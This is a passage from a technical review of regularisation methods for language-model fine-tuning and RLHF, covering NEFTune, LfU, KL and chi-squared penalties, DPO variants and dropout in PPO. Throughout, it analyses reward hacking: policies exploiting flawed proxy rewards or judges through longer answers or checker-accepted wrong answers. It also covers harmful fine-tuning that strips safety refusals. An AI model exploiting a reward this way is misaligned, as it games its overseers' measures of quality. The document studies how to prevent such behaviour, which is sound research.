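Jain and colleagues suggest that ordinary tuning overfits to details of the dataset, such as its formatting, exact wording and answer length, and that noise leaves the model freer to use what it learned in pretraining. To test this, they compared LLaMA-2-7B models tuned on Alpaca with and without noise, switching the noise off during measurement. The noise-trained model had a clearly higher loss on Alpaca and a slightly lower one on Evol-Instruct, which neither model had trained on. Its answers to Alpaca prompts also shared fewer word sequences with the training answers.

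This is consistent with reduced overfitting, but reduced overfitting does not account for the size of the gain. If overfitting were lowering the ordinary model's score, stopping its training earlier should have raised it. With ChatGPT as judge, the ordinary model scored 40.5% after one pass through the data, 48.3% after three and 47.5% after nine. The model trained with noise scored 55.1% after one pass.

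The answers in Alpaca come from text-davinci-003, which is also the baseline in AlpacaEval. A model that learned to answer exactly as its training data does should therefore score about 50%. Better generalisation from Alpaca could explain a rise from 30% to 50%, but a score of 65% requires answers that the judge prefers to text-davinci-003's more often than not. An obvious possible explanation for that preference is that the answers are longer.

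### Answer length and the judge's preference

Noise nearly tripled the length of the answers on Alpaca and made them longer on every other dataset. Jain and colleagues checked whether length alone could produce the gain. They took LLaMA-1, the previous generation of the model, tuned it on Alpaca, and tried to lengthen its answers in other ways:

| Model | Win rate (GPT-4) | Characters per answer |
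|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 32.4% | 375 |
| Ordinary tuning, unable to stop before 250 tokens | 38.6% | 1,111 |
| Ordinary tuning, with a prompt for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.0% | 621 |
| Tuning with noise | 62.0% | 1,058 |

Neither control establishes whether longer answers explain the gain. Asking for a long and comprehensive answer recovers about half of it, even though the answers are still much shorter than the noise-trained model's. Preventing the model from stopping matches that length but adds only six points. However, a model that would otherwise have finished probably pads its answer, so this control may be weak evidence about longer answers with more content.

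Some other measurements suggest that longer answers don't fully explain the higher win rate. Gaussian noise produced longer answers than uniform noise (1,371 characters against 1,062) but a slightly lower win rate. At α = 15, answers shrank to 820 characters, while the win rate stayed within a point of its level at α = 5. The noise-trained models also repeated themselves about as often as models trained without noise, so the extra text was not simply repetition.

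The measured gain also depends heavily on the judge. For the two LLaMA-2 models tuned on Alpaca, it was 34.9 points with GPT-4 as judge and 14.3 with ChatGPT. On ShareGPT, the figures were 7.5 points and less than one. Jain and colleagues compared answers to 140 prompts themselves, in random order, and preferred the noise-trained model 88 times and the ordinary one 30 times, with 22 ties. Excluding ties, the noise-trained model won 75% of the time, compared with 93% when GPT-4 judged the same two models directly. Answer length may have influenced the researchers' choices too.

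A judge of this kind is a proxy for answer quality. NEFTune never trains against it, but a side effect of the noise raises the judge's scores. The same problem could arise with a regulariser for reinforcement learning, where policies can learn to exploit a judge. If the regulariser lengthens answers and the evaluation rewards length, its score will improve whether or not it has reduced exploitation.

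### Replications

A fairer comparison starts from a model that already gives long answers. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, had another model improve them, and tuned three models on the result. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version that compares each model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. Adding NEFTune raised LLaMA-2-7B's win rate from 6.00% to 7.88% and lengthened its answers by only 4%. The gain was 0.32 points for LLaMA-2-13B and 0.20 for Mistral-7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, two models improved slightly and the third got slightly worse. With length nearly fixed, NEFTune still helped one model but had almost no benefit for the other two.

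Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, tested NEFTune by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on seven smaller datasets. It raised the win rate on the original AlpacaEval for six of them, by between 0.6 and 10.1 points, and lowered it by 2.6 points for LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The average change was about three points. On 18 conventional language tasks, the average score changed by less than one point for every dataset.

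A third report, *SymNoise* (2023), describes a symmetric form of embedding noise that reaches 69.04% in the original Alpaca experiment. But it takes its scores for ordinary tuning and NEFTune from Jain and colleagues, so it is not an independent check on either.

Tests without a judge avoid the problem of length preference. Jain and colleagues found that noise made no visible change to scores on four standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Christophe and colleagues scored their models on medical exam questions by the probability they assigned to each possible answer, so the length of generated text could not affect the score. On MedQA, noise raised Mistral-7B from 54.3% to 60.7% and the larger Mixtral from 62.6% to 66.9%. On questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), it lowered their scores by 0.7 and 2.6 points respectively.

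The most recent comparison is less favourable. Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient LLMs*, tuned Qwen3-1.7B on about 21,500 examples for ten epochs. Their strongest NEFTune setting, α = 10, improved the average over eight benchmarks by only 0.8% relative to ordinary tuning, but some individual scores changed much more, in both directions. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, noise raised the score from 58.8 to 65.6. On MATH, a set of competition problems, ordinary tuning had already lowered the score from the untuned model's 33.8 to 24.3, and noise lowered it further, to 19.7.

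The IFEval result suggests that noise can improve instruction following without relying on a judge's preferences, although longer answers would more easily meet the minimum length that some of the test's instructions set. The decline on MATH is harder to reconcile with the idea that noise helps a model keep what it learned in pretraining. The decline also grew with the amount of noise, with MATH scores of 23.7, 19.7 and 18.3 at α = 5, 10 and 15.

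In the same experiment, methods that explicitly held the model near its starting point did much better on average. L2-SP, which penalises the distance between the new and the original weights, improved the average by 15.3%. Adding a KL term towards the original model's predictions improved it by 17.0%. Both restored the mathematics score, but the models learned less of the new behaviour than with ordinary tuning, scoring 41.8 and 49.2 on IFEval. Daras and colleagues' own method, which softens both models' predictions before matching them, improved the average by 20.3%, but its IFEval score of 52.3 was also lower than with ordinary tuning.

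### An undesirable update in place of random noise

Random noise moves the embeddings in directions unrelated to what the model is learning. *Learning from the Undesirable* (LfU; Nam, Kim and Jeong, 2026) instead perturbs the model in a direction that makes it worse at the training task, then trains it to resist that change.

The method attaches temporary LoRA matrices θ_aux to the model's weights θ. It then takes one gradient step that increases the fine-tuning loss:

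$$\theta_{\text{aux}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{aux}} + \eta\,\frac{\nabla \ell_{\text{SFT}}}{\lVert \nabla \ell_{\text{SFT}} \rVert}.$$

The step size η was 0.1 in the main experiments. The same example then passes through the model with and without the harmful update, giving internal representations h′ and h at each of the K layers and T output tokens. The training loss adds the average squared distance between them:

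$$\ell = \ell_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t,l}\lVert h_{l,t} - h'_{l,t}\rVert^2 .$$

The optimiser treats h as a fixed target, so it adjusts the weights to keep the perturbed model's representations close to the unperturbed ones. This is a consistency loss like the one in R-Drop, but it compares internal representations and uses a deliberate perturbation instead of random dropout masks.

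Nam and colleagues tuned four models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and tested them on 11 tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on three mathematics tests was 51.5 with ordinary tuning, 53.4 with NEFTune and 54.2 with LfU. Across the four models, LfU beat NEFTune in mathematics by 0.2 to 0.9 points. On tasks outside mathematics, the differences were mostly below one point, though LfU usually scored higher.

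The gap is larger with Alpagasus Dolly 3k, a small set of mixed instructions that are not mainly about mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.9 in mathematics before tuning, 37.0 after ordinary tuning, 39.0 with NEFTune and 43.2 with LfU. The 16.8% improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative change from 37.0 to 43.2. LfU's advantage over NEFTune was 2.7 points for Mistral-7B but only 0.2 for LLaMA-2-7B.

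NEFTune itself beat ordinary tuning in mathematics in all eight of these comparisons, but not in Daras and colleagues' experiment. The two findings need not conflict, because the mathematics tests here are mostly easier than MATH, and the models and training data also differ. Both papers use NEFTune as a baseline for a new method, so the researchers had less reason to tune it carefully, although Daras and colleagues did try three noise levels.

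LfU also makes training slower. For Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary training step took 1.4 seconds and an LfU step took 4.1. A faster version, which shifts the representations directly instead of using LoRA matrices, took 2.3 seconds per step and scored 53.2 in mathematics, slightly below NEFTune.

The direction of the perturbation probably does not fully explain LfU's advantage. Jain and colleagues found that random embedding noise did better than FreeLB, an older method that searches for the most damaging noise (67.5% against 63.5%, with ChatGPT as judge). LfU differs from FreeLB in where it applies the perturbation and in adding a consistency loss.

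### Noisy inputs and harmful fine-tuning

Adding noise during training can make a model more tolerant of noisy inputs, but most of the evidence comes from noise in the text rather than in the embeddings. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that randomly varying how words were split into tokens during fine-tuning made a Llama model with about a billion parameters more robust to random perturbations, without reducing its performance on ordinary text. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that fine-tuning on misspelt inputs raised weak models' scores on a robustness measure by 7 to 16 points but did not improve the scores of models that were already robust. Simply adding this fine-tuning to a finished model also reduced its accuracy on other tasks to nearly zero.

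The effect of embedding noise on safety is less certain. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, a combined score for truthfulness, toxicity and ethics changed by less than a point on four of the seven datasets. It fell by 2.3 and 3.9 points on two others and rose by 9.3 points on the last.

Nam and colleagues tested whether safety training survives later tampering. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests using 5,000 examples, then trained it for five steps on harmful answers. Those five steps raised the share of harmful requests in HEx-PHI that the model complied with from 2.7% to 34.8% when the safety training was ordinary, from 2.4% to 29.1% when it used NEFTune, and from 2.4% to 5.8% when it used LfU. On a second set, PureBad, the rates after the harmful training were 55%, 37% and 10%, respectively.

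Embedding noise thus made the refusals a little harder to remove, and LfU made them much harder. But the consistency loss in LfU is not specific to refusals. It protects whatever the model learns from the fine-tuning data, so it might make a bad habit equally persistent. Evidence from Feng and colleagues suggests that dropout might have a similar effect.

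## The KL penalty and the decline measured under a learned reward

The experiments with dropout and embedding noise did not train a policy against a flawed reward. Gao and colleagues designed an experiment to measure how far a policy exploits such a reward, and many later studies copy it. The KL penalty is the standard regulariser in these experiments, and most of the alternatives below try to improve on it.

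### A gold model in place of human raters

Measuring the decline with human raters would require many labels at many points in training, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold model. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses and marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

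They optimised with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the output is the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n changes no weights, and its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats.

The gold model makes the measurement cheap and exact, but it is only a model of human preferences, so a flaw it shares with the proxy would not show up as a decline.

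### The rise and fall of the gold reward

In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the initial policy's reward set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α, which sets the early gain, and β, which sets the later decline, are constants fitted separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

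The second curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. The gain falls to zero when d is e times its value at the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence there. For best-of-n, the corresponding KL factor is 4. However, reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so a safe KL budget for one method is a poor guide to a safe budget for the other.

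The decline began later with larger proxies. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Four passes through the same data were no better than a single pass, but four times as much data gave a substantial improvement. A 6-billion-parameter policy, which started from a higher score, gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

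Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting responses with a proxy score one point higher then raises the expected gold score by

$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)}+\text{Var(noise)}}$$

points. With equal variances, half of each gain is real. This is disappointing, but the gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are always better in the training data, for example, a proxy may go on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

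Fresh labels should therefore help, and the fitted curve gives a rough estimate of how much. If developers split the same distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each, the predicted gold reward rises by βd log k. At the distance where single-stage training peaks, four stages would more than double the gain. This estimate assumes the constants stay the same from stage to stage, which the experiments did not test.

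### How far the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. The true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons reveal something about some of them. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, no policy within a KL budget K can gain more than

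$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

When pM is 300, increasing the KL budget beyond about 6.4 nats cannot raise this ceiling. With ten times as many comparisons, the useful budget grows to 8.7 nats, but the ceiling rises by only 17%.

This is a severe simplification, because in this model a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset, while a real reward model generalises to them. Even so, the predicted dependence on data fitted well when Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting the reference policy, so the result may not hold for PPO.

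### A penalty that resembles early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with several strengths of KL penalty. Policies at the same distance from the starting point had the same gold reward, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the run level off at a shorter distance, much as stopping an unpenalised run early would have done.

With the penalty, the proxy reward was higher at any given KL divergence but the gold reward was not, so the gap between the two scores widened. Clipping in PPO, which also slows the policy's movement, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why. They warn that these results may be sensitive to the training settings.

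Early stopping still helps if a developer knows when to stop. But the proxy reward keeps rising after actual quality peaks, so developers need another measure of quality to choose a stopping point or a penalty strength.

### The policy that a KL penalty favours

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see in the policy that training would reach if it ran to the optimum. For a reward r and a penalty coefficient β, that policy is

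$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is a standard result, which Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use as a building block. It follows from rewriting the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

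The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

Suppose that the reference model produces an exploit with probability 0.001, that the exploit earns a reward of 10, and that every other answer earns 1. The odds of the exploit under the optimal policy are

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times e^{9/\beta}.$$

Raising β from 1 to 3 reduces the exponential from about 8,100 to about 20 and the exploit's probability from 89% to 2%.

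The same change in β also holds back legitimate learning. On another prompt, suppose that a better kind of answer has reference probability 0.1 and deserves its reward of 3, while ordinary answers again earn 1. The optimal policies are then:

| β | Probability of the exploit | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 1 | 89% | 45% |
| 2 | 8% | 23% |
| 3 | 2% | 18% |
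| 10 | 0.2% | 12% |

Raising β from 1 to 3 nearly eliminates the exploit, but also removes most of the improvement on the other prompt. The formula depends only on the reference probability and the reward, so an excellent answer with a reference probability of 0.001 and a deserved reward of 10 would get the same probability as the exploit.

The penalty is also weak against exploits that are already common in the reference model's outputs. Suppose the reference model puts 30% of its wrong answers to a hard question in a box, and a box earns 1 point. Boxing every wrong answer adds at most log(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats, to the KL divergence. With DeepSeekMath's coefficient of 0.04, the penalty is about 0.05 for a reward of 1. At the same coefficient, the optimal policy would favour even a rare exploit worth 1 extra point unless its probability under the reference model was below about one in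 70 billion. Real training runs usually stop long before they reach the optimum, so the limited number of updates may restrain them more than such a small penalty does.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The exploit in this example has a fixed reward. If rewards can be arbitrarily large, a KL penalty may fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the proxy's error. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from it arbitrarily close to zero. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

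Such a policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time and very rarely produces a response with an enormous error. Suppose an error above t has probability 1/t² under the reference model and 10/t under the new policy. This raises the average reward by about 10 whatever t is. The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00015 nats at t = 1,000,000. If the reference probability had a light tail, such as e^(−t), the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either value of t. When true value is light-tailed, its average barely rises, because nearly all the policy's responses are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

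Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the true value of the optimal policy grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. Taken literally, this would justify using almost no penalty. But it conflicts with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, probably because it assumes independence, which Kwa and colleagues accept seems not to hold in practice. For example, a proxy that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on those answers, and the errors can grow as true value falls.

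The scores of current reward models are probably not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of random or model-written sequences. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

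A bounded reward, such as the 0 or 1 returned by a checker, rules out the catastrophic case. It can still have ordinary exploits, like the wrong answer in a box.

### Chi-squared penalties

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. A chi-squared penalty replaces this exponential growth with linear growth. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define the divergence as

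$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

With the chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by 1 + (r − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the reference model's average reward, provided that no factor is negative. In the example above, at β = 1, the exploit's probability rises tenfold, to 1%, compared with 89% under the KL penalty. The better answer on the other prompt rises to 28%. The KL penalty at β = 3 allows more of the exploit (2%) and less of the improvement (18%), so the chi-squared penalty gives the better trade-off in this case. It does so because it limits increases in rare responses more than in common ones, which means it would limit a rare, excellent answer as much as a rare exploit.

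The chi-squared divergence also has a direct link to the reward model's accuracy. Let e be the error of the reward model on a response. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new policy satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\big| \le \sqrt{1+2D_{\chi^2}}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

The second factor is the typical error on the reference model's own responses, and the first is the most that changing the policy can multiply that error. If the exploit is really worth 0 and all other scores are exact, the typical error under the reference model is 0.32. The KL-optimal policy at β = 1 multiplies this by 28, giving an average error of 8.9. Under the chi-squared penalty, the error is multiplied by at most 1.04.

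A related line of work applies the penalty to a policy's behaviour over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) regularises the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes in them. Small changes in individual actions can add up to very different situations, and a penalty on actions alone may miss this. In every environment the paper tested, its method gave a higher true reward than a penalty on actions, and the chi-squared version often did better than the KL version. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the theory sets the penalty's strength at σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.44σ, and a perfect proxy needs no penalty. To use this rule,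 a developer has to estimate r, which again requires some measurement of the true reward.

### Supervised loss as a regulariser

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, rearranges the formula for the KL-optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

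Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels Z(x) and leaves a loss that trains the policy directly on pairs of responses. This loss has the KL penalty built in, but overoptimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in win rate.

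Liu and colleagues illustrate one cause with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain only one comparison, in which a is preferred to b. The DPO loss depends on the ratio of their probabilities, so it reaches its minimum when b has probability zero. The remaining probability can be split between a and c in any proportion, although c is the worst response.

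Their remedy, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), adds the ordinary supervised loss on preferred responses, which is −log π(a) in this example. The combined loss is lowest when a has all the probability. Liu and colleagues derive this term by choosing the reward model cautiously. Among reward models that fit the data reasonably well, they pick one that gives the policy a low score relative to a baseline, so that the policy does not favour a response merely because the data leave its value uncertain. Mathematically, this preference for low scores reduces to a supervised loss on the baseline's responses.

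Huang and colleagues dispute how far this guarantee extends, because it relies on a convexity condition that large language models do not meet. They prove that without this condition, combining DPO with a supervised loss can fail. Their method changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. They prove that the amount of data the method needs depends on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match, rather than every possible policy. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward, so it is more useful for identifying which policies are learnable than for estimating how many labels a developer should buy.

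Neither method can correct a preference in the labels. If raters consistently favoured wrong answers with tidy layouts, the supervised loss would train the policy to imitate those answers.

### Penalising tokens outside the reward model's data

A KL penalty measures distance from the starting policy, but the proxy reward model's accuracy depends on distance from the proxy's own training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measure that second distance directly. Their reward model keeps its language-modelling output alongside the new score, and they train it to predict both the preferences and the tokens in the preference data. They treat a token as unsupported if the model gives it a probability below 0.0001 in its context.

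Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), changes the value function, the estimate of future reward that PPO uses to compute advantages. The target value is a fixed low number (−15 in the main experiments) after an unsupported token and the usual target after any other token. The policy therefore learns to avoid unsupported tokens but is otherwise free to move far from its starting point.

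Dai and colleagues tested whether the proxy is less accurate on responses that contain unsupported tokens. In three training runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons when the responses had no unsupported tokens, and on 58% to 62% when they had some. As ordinary PPO continued, responses with unsupported tokens became more common and the gold reward declined.

They then repeated the gold-reward experiment with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter policy. BSPO's gold reward kept rising with all three proxies and finished highest, while most of the other methods eventually declined. A KL penalty prevented the decline only near the starting policy, whereas BSPO also avoided it at larger KL divergences. This is a stronger result than early stopping, which only selects a point on the same reward curve,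 because BSPO reaches a higher gold reward.

A test without a gold model gave a similar ranking. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o to compare responses from different stages of training with the starting model's. PPO's win rate fell from 51% after 79 steps to 47% after 158, while BSPO's rose from 58% to 62%. An ensemble that used the lowest of several reward models' scores stayed between 52% and 53%.

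BSPO depends on a reasonable threshold, and learning was slower at 0.001 and at 0.0000001. More basically, it addresses only the errors that come from unfamiliar text. A boxed wrong answer consists of familiar tokens, so if the reward model overrates it, BSPO will not correct the exploit. Dai and colleagues acknowledge their assumption that the reward model has learned the preferences in its own data well.

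### One penalty for stability and distance

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that PPO's clipping and the KL penalty are together too restrictive once the latest policy has moved far from the original, because the next policy then has to stay close to both. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[A] - \beta\big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)\big),$$

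where A is the advantage, π₀ the original policy and π_t the latest one. This is the same as a single KL penalty towards a blend of the two, proportional to π₀^α π_t^(1−α). As training proceeds, the blend moves with the policy.

On a dialogue task, PPO with this double penalty won 88% of comparisons against the starting model, and standard PPO won 81%. The main method, which turns the objective into a weighted supervised loss, averaged 92% over three tasks, against 85% for GRPO. In a separate test with a reward model trained on human preferences, the main method won 54% of length-controlled comparisons with the starting model and its answers were slightly shorter, so longer answers do not seem to explain its advantage there.

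These are win rates according to language model judges, so they measure quality but not the gap between a proxy and a gold reward. The formula suggests that the long-run protection is weak. If the advantages stayed fixed and every update reached its optimum, repeated updates would converge to

$$\pi \propto \pi_0\exp\!\Big(\frac{A}{\alpha\beta}\Big).$$

That is the solution for an ordinary KL penalty with coefficient αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, values that He and colleagues used in their ablations, the coefficient is only 0.005. The double penalty keeps each step small, but the policy can eventually move far from the original. Setting α = 0 is equivalent to resetting the reference at every step, so no penalty keeps the policy close to the original. He and colleagues observed reward hacking at that setting, with needlessly long responses, 8% of which lacked the end-of-response token.

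### Keeping or dropping the penalty with verifiable rewards

Developers who train on checkable answers differ in how they use the KL penalty. Tulu 3 and R1-Zero both kept one, though R1-Zero's was very weak. He et al. cite Yu et al. (2025) as showing that developers can omit the penalty entirely when rewards are verifiable, and they regard its use as a choice that depends on the task.

One of the original reasons for the KL penalty does not apply to a rule-based checker, which has no training data and so does not become less accurate merely because a response is unlike earlier ones. The penalty may still keep the policy from collapsing to a single kind of output, but it also discourages the large changes that learning to reason can require.

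Removing a very small penalty probably loses little protection. If β = 0.04 and a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, a right answer that the reference model produces once in a million attempts would dominate the optimal policy, with odds of about 72,000 to 1. The same would be true of an equally rare wrong answer that the checker accepted by mistake.

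## Dropout in the policy during reinforcement learning

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually turn dropout off in the policy, because its random masks disturb the probabilities that PPO and the KL penalty rely on. A simple fix lets policies for simulated robots train stably with dropout. In video games, moderate dropout has sometimes helped policies perform better on levels not used in training. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether dropout also makes a policy less likely to exploit a flawed reward.

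### Why developers turn it off

PPO uses the probability of each token at two points. In the rollout phase, the policy generates responses and the training program records the probability of each token. In the learning phase, the program computes these probabilities again and divides the new value by the old one. Before the first weight update, the ratio should be exactly 1 for every token because the policy has not changed. With dropout on, each pass through the network draws a new mask, which moves the ratio away from 1.

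Huang and colleagues, who reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work, gave this as their reason for disabling dropout and added that dropout makes the KL penalty unreliable. *Tulu 3* also sets dropout to zero for reward models and policies. It warns that if the two sets of probabilities differ drastically, clipping could affect every ratio and leave no gradient. Both reports follow a 2019 OpenAI paper, so the practice is about as old as RLHF for language models.

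Dropout introduces small errors into the KL penalty that add up over a long response. If the policy still has the same weights as the reference model, but dropout makes their predictions differ by 0.01 nats per token on average, the measured divergence over 500 tokens is 5 nats, when the true figure is zero. That is nearly as much divergence as choosing the best of 1,000 responses would produce. This false penalty also varies randomly between responses, which adds noise to the reward.

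Dropout is rare in other kinds of reinforcement learning too. In *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Hausknecht and Wagener (2022) surveyed six popular open-source frameworks and found none that supported it. They added dropout to the policy networks in three frameworks and trained the networks on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. In one framework, all 16 PPO runs with dropout crashed after producing invalid numbers. In another, every run finished, but PPO's score fell by 21% on average.

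### How mismatched masks distort an update

To measure the mismatch, Hausknecht and Wagener took newly initialised networks and passed the same input through each of them twice, with a different mask each time. They found the likeliest action under the first mask and computed its log probability under the second. (The actions here are continuous, so these are strictly probability densities.) In a small four-layer GPT, the kind of network that language models use, the average was −0.83 without dropout and −1.14 with 10% dropout. The difference corresponds to a ratio of

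$$e^{-1.14-(-0.83)} = e^{-0.31} \approx 0.73.$$

The same calculation at other dropout rates gives these ratios:

| Dropout rate | Simple three-layer network | Four-layer GPT |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 25% | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.74 | 0.19 |

A dropout rate of 10% disturbs the GPT about as much as a rate of 75% disturbs the simple network. Hausknecht and Wagener report that the mismatch grows as training proceeds. A large pretrained language model may react differently from a small untrained one, so 0.73 is only a rough guide to the effect in RLHF.

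Not every ratio falls. If m is the first mask and m′ the second, the average ratio over actions a sampled in situation s is

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s,m)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s,m')}{\pi(a\mid s,m)} = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s,m') = 1.$$

Low ratios for some actions therefore come with high ratios for others. With PPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, the effect of a ratio outside the range depends on the sign of the advantage:

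| Ratio before any learning | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | Update raises the probability | No gradient |
| 1.30 | No gradient | Update lowers the probability |

If the ratio is 0.73 and the advantage is −1, PPO uses the smaller of −0.73 and −0.8. This is −0.8, a constant, so the update does nothing to discourage the bad action. If the advantage is +1, PPO uses the smaller of 0.73 and 0.8. This is 0.73, which still depends on the policy, so a good action keeps its gradient. Losing the whole gradient, as *Tulu 3* warns can happen, is therefore a worst case, and PPO more typically loses part of what it could have learned from the rollouts. The remaining updates outside the clipping range all move the ratio back towards 1, so they partly train the network to give the same answer under different masks.

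Methods without clipping fare worse. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) minimises −A log π(a | s, m′), where A is the advantage. The gradient of the logarithm contains a factor of 1/π, which becomes huge when the second mask makes a sampled action very unlikely. Some PPO implementations stop updating once the policy seems to have moved too far, and the mismatch between masks can trigger this rule before the first update. Hausknecht and Wagener had to disable early stopping to get ordinary PPO to learn with dropout.

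### Making the mask part of the action

The fix is to save each mask during the rollout and apply it again during the update. Hausknecht and Wagener justify this by imagining that the policy chooses both an action and a mask. The joint probability is

$$\pi_\theta(a, m \mid s) = p(m)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s,m),$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and p(m) is the fixed probability of drawing mask m. The reward depends on the action but not directly on the mask, so the advantage is unchanged. Because p(m) does not depend on the weights either, it disappears from the gradient:

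$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a,m\mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s,m).$$

It also cancels from PPO's ratio:

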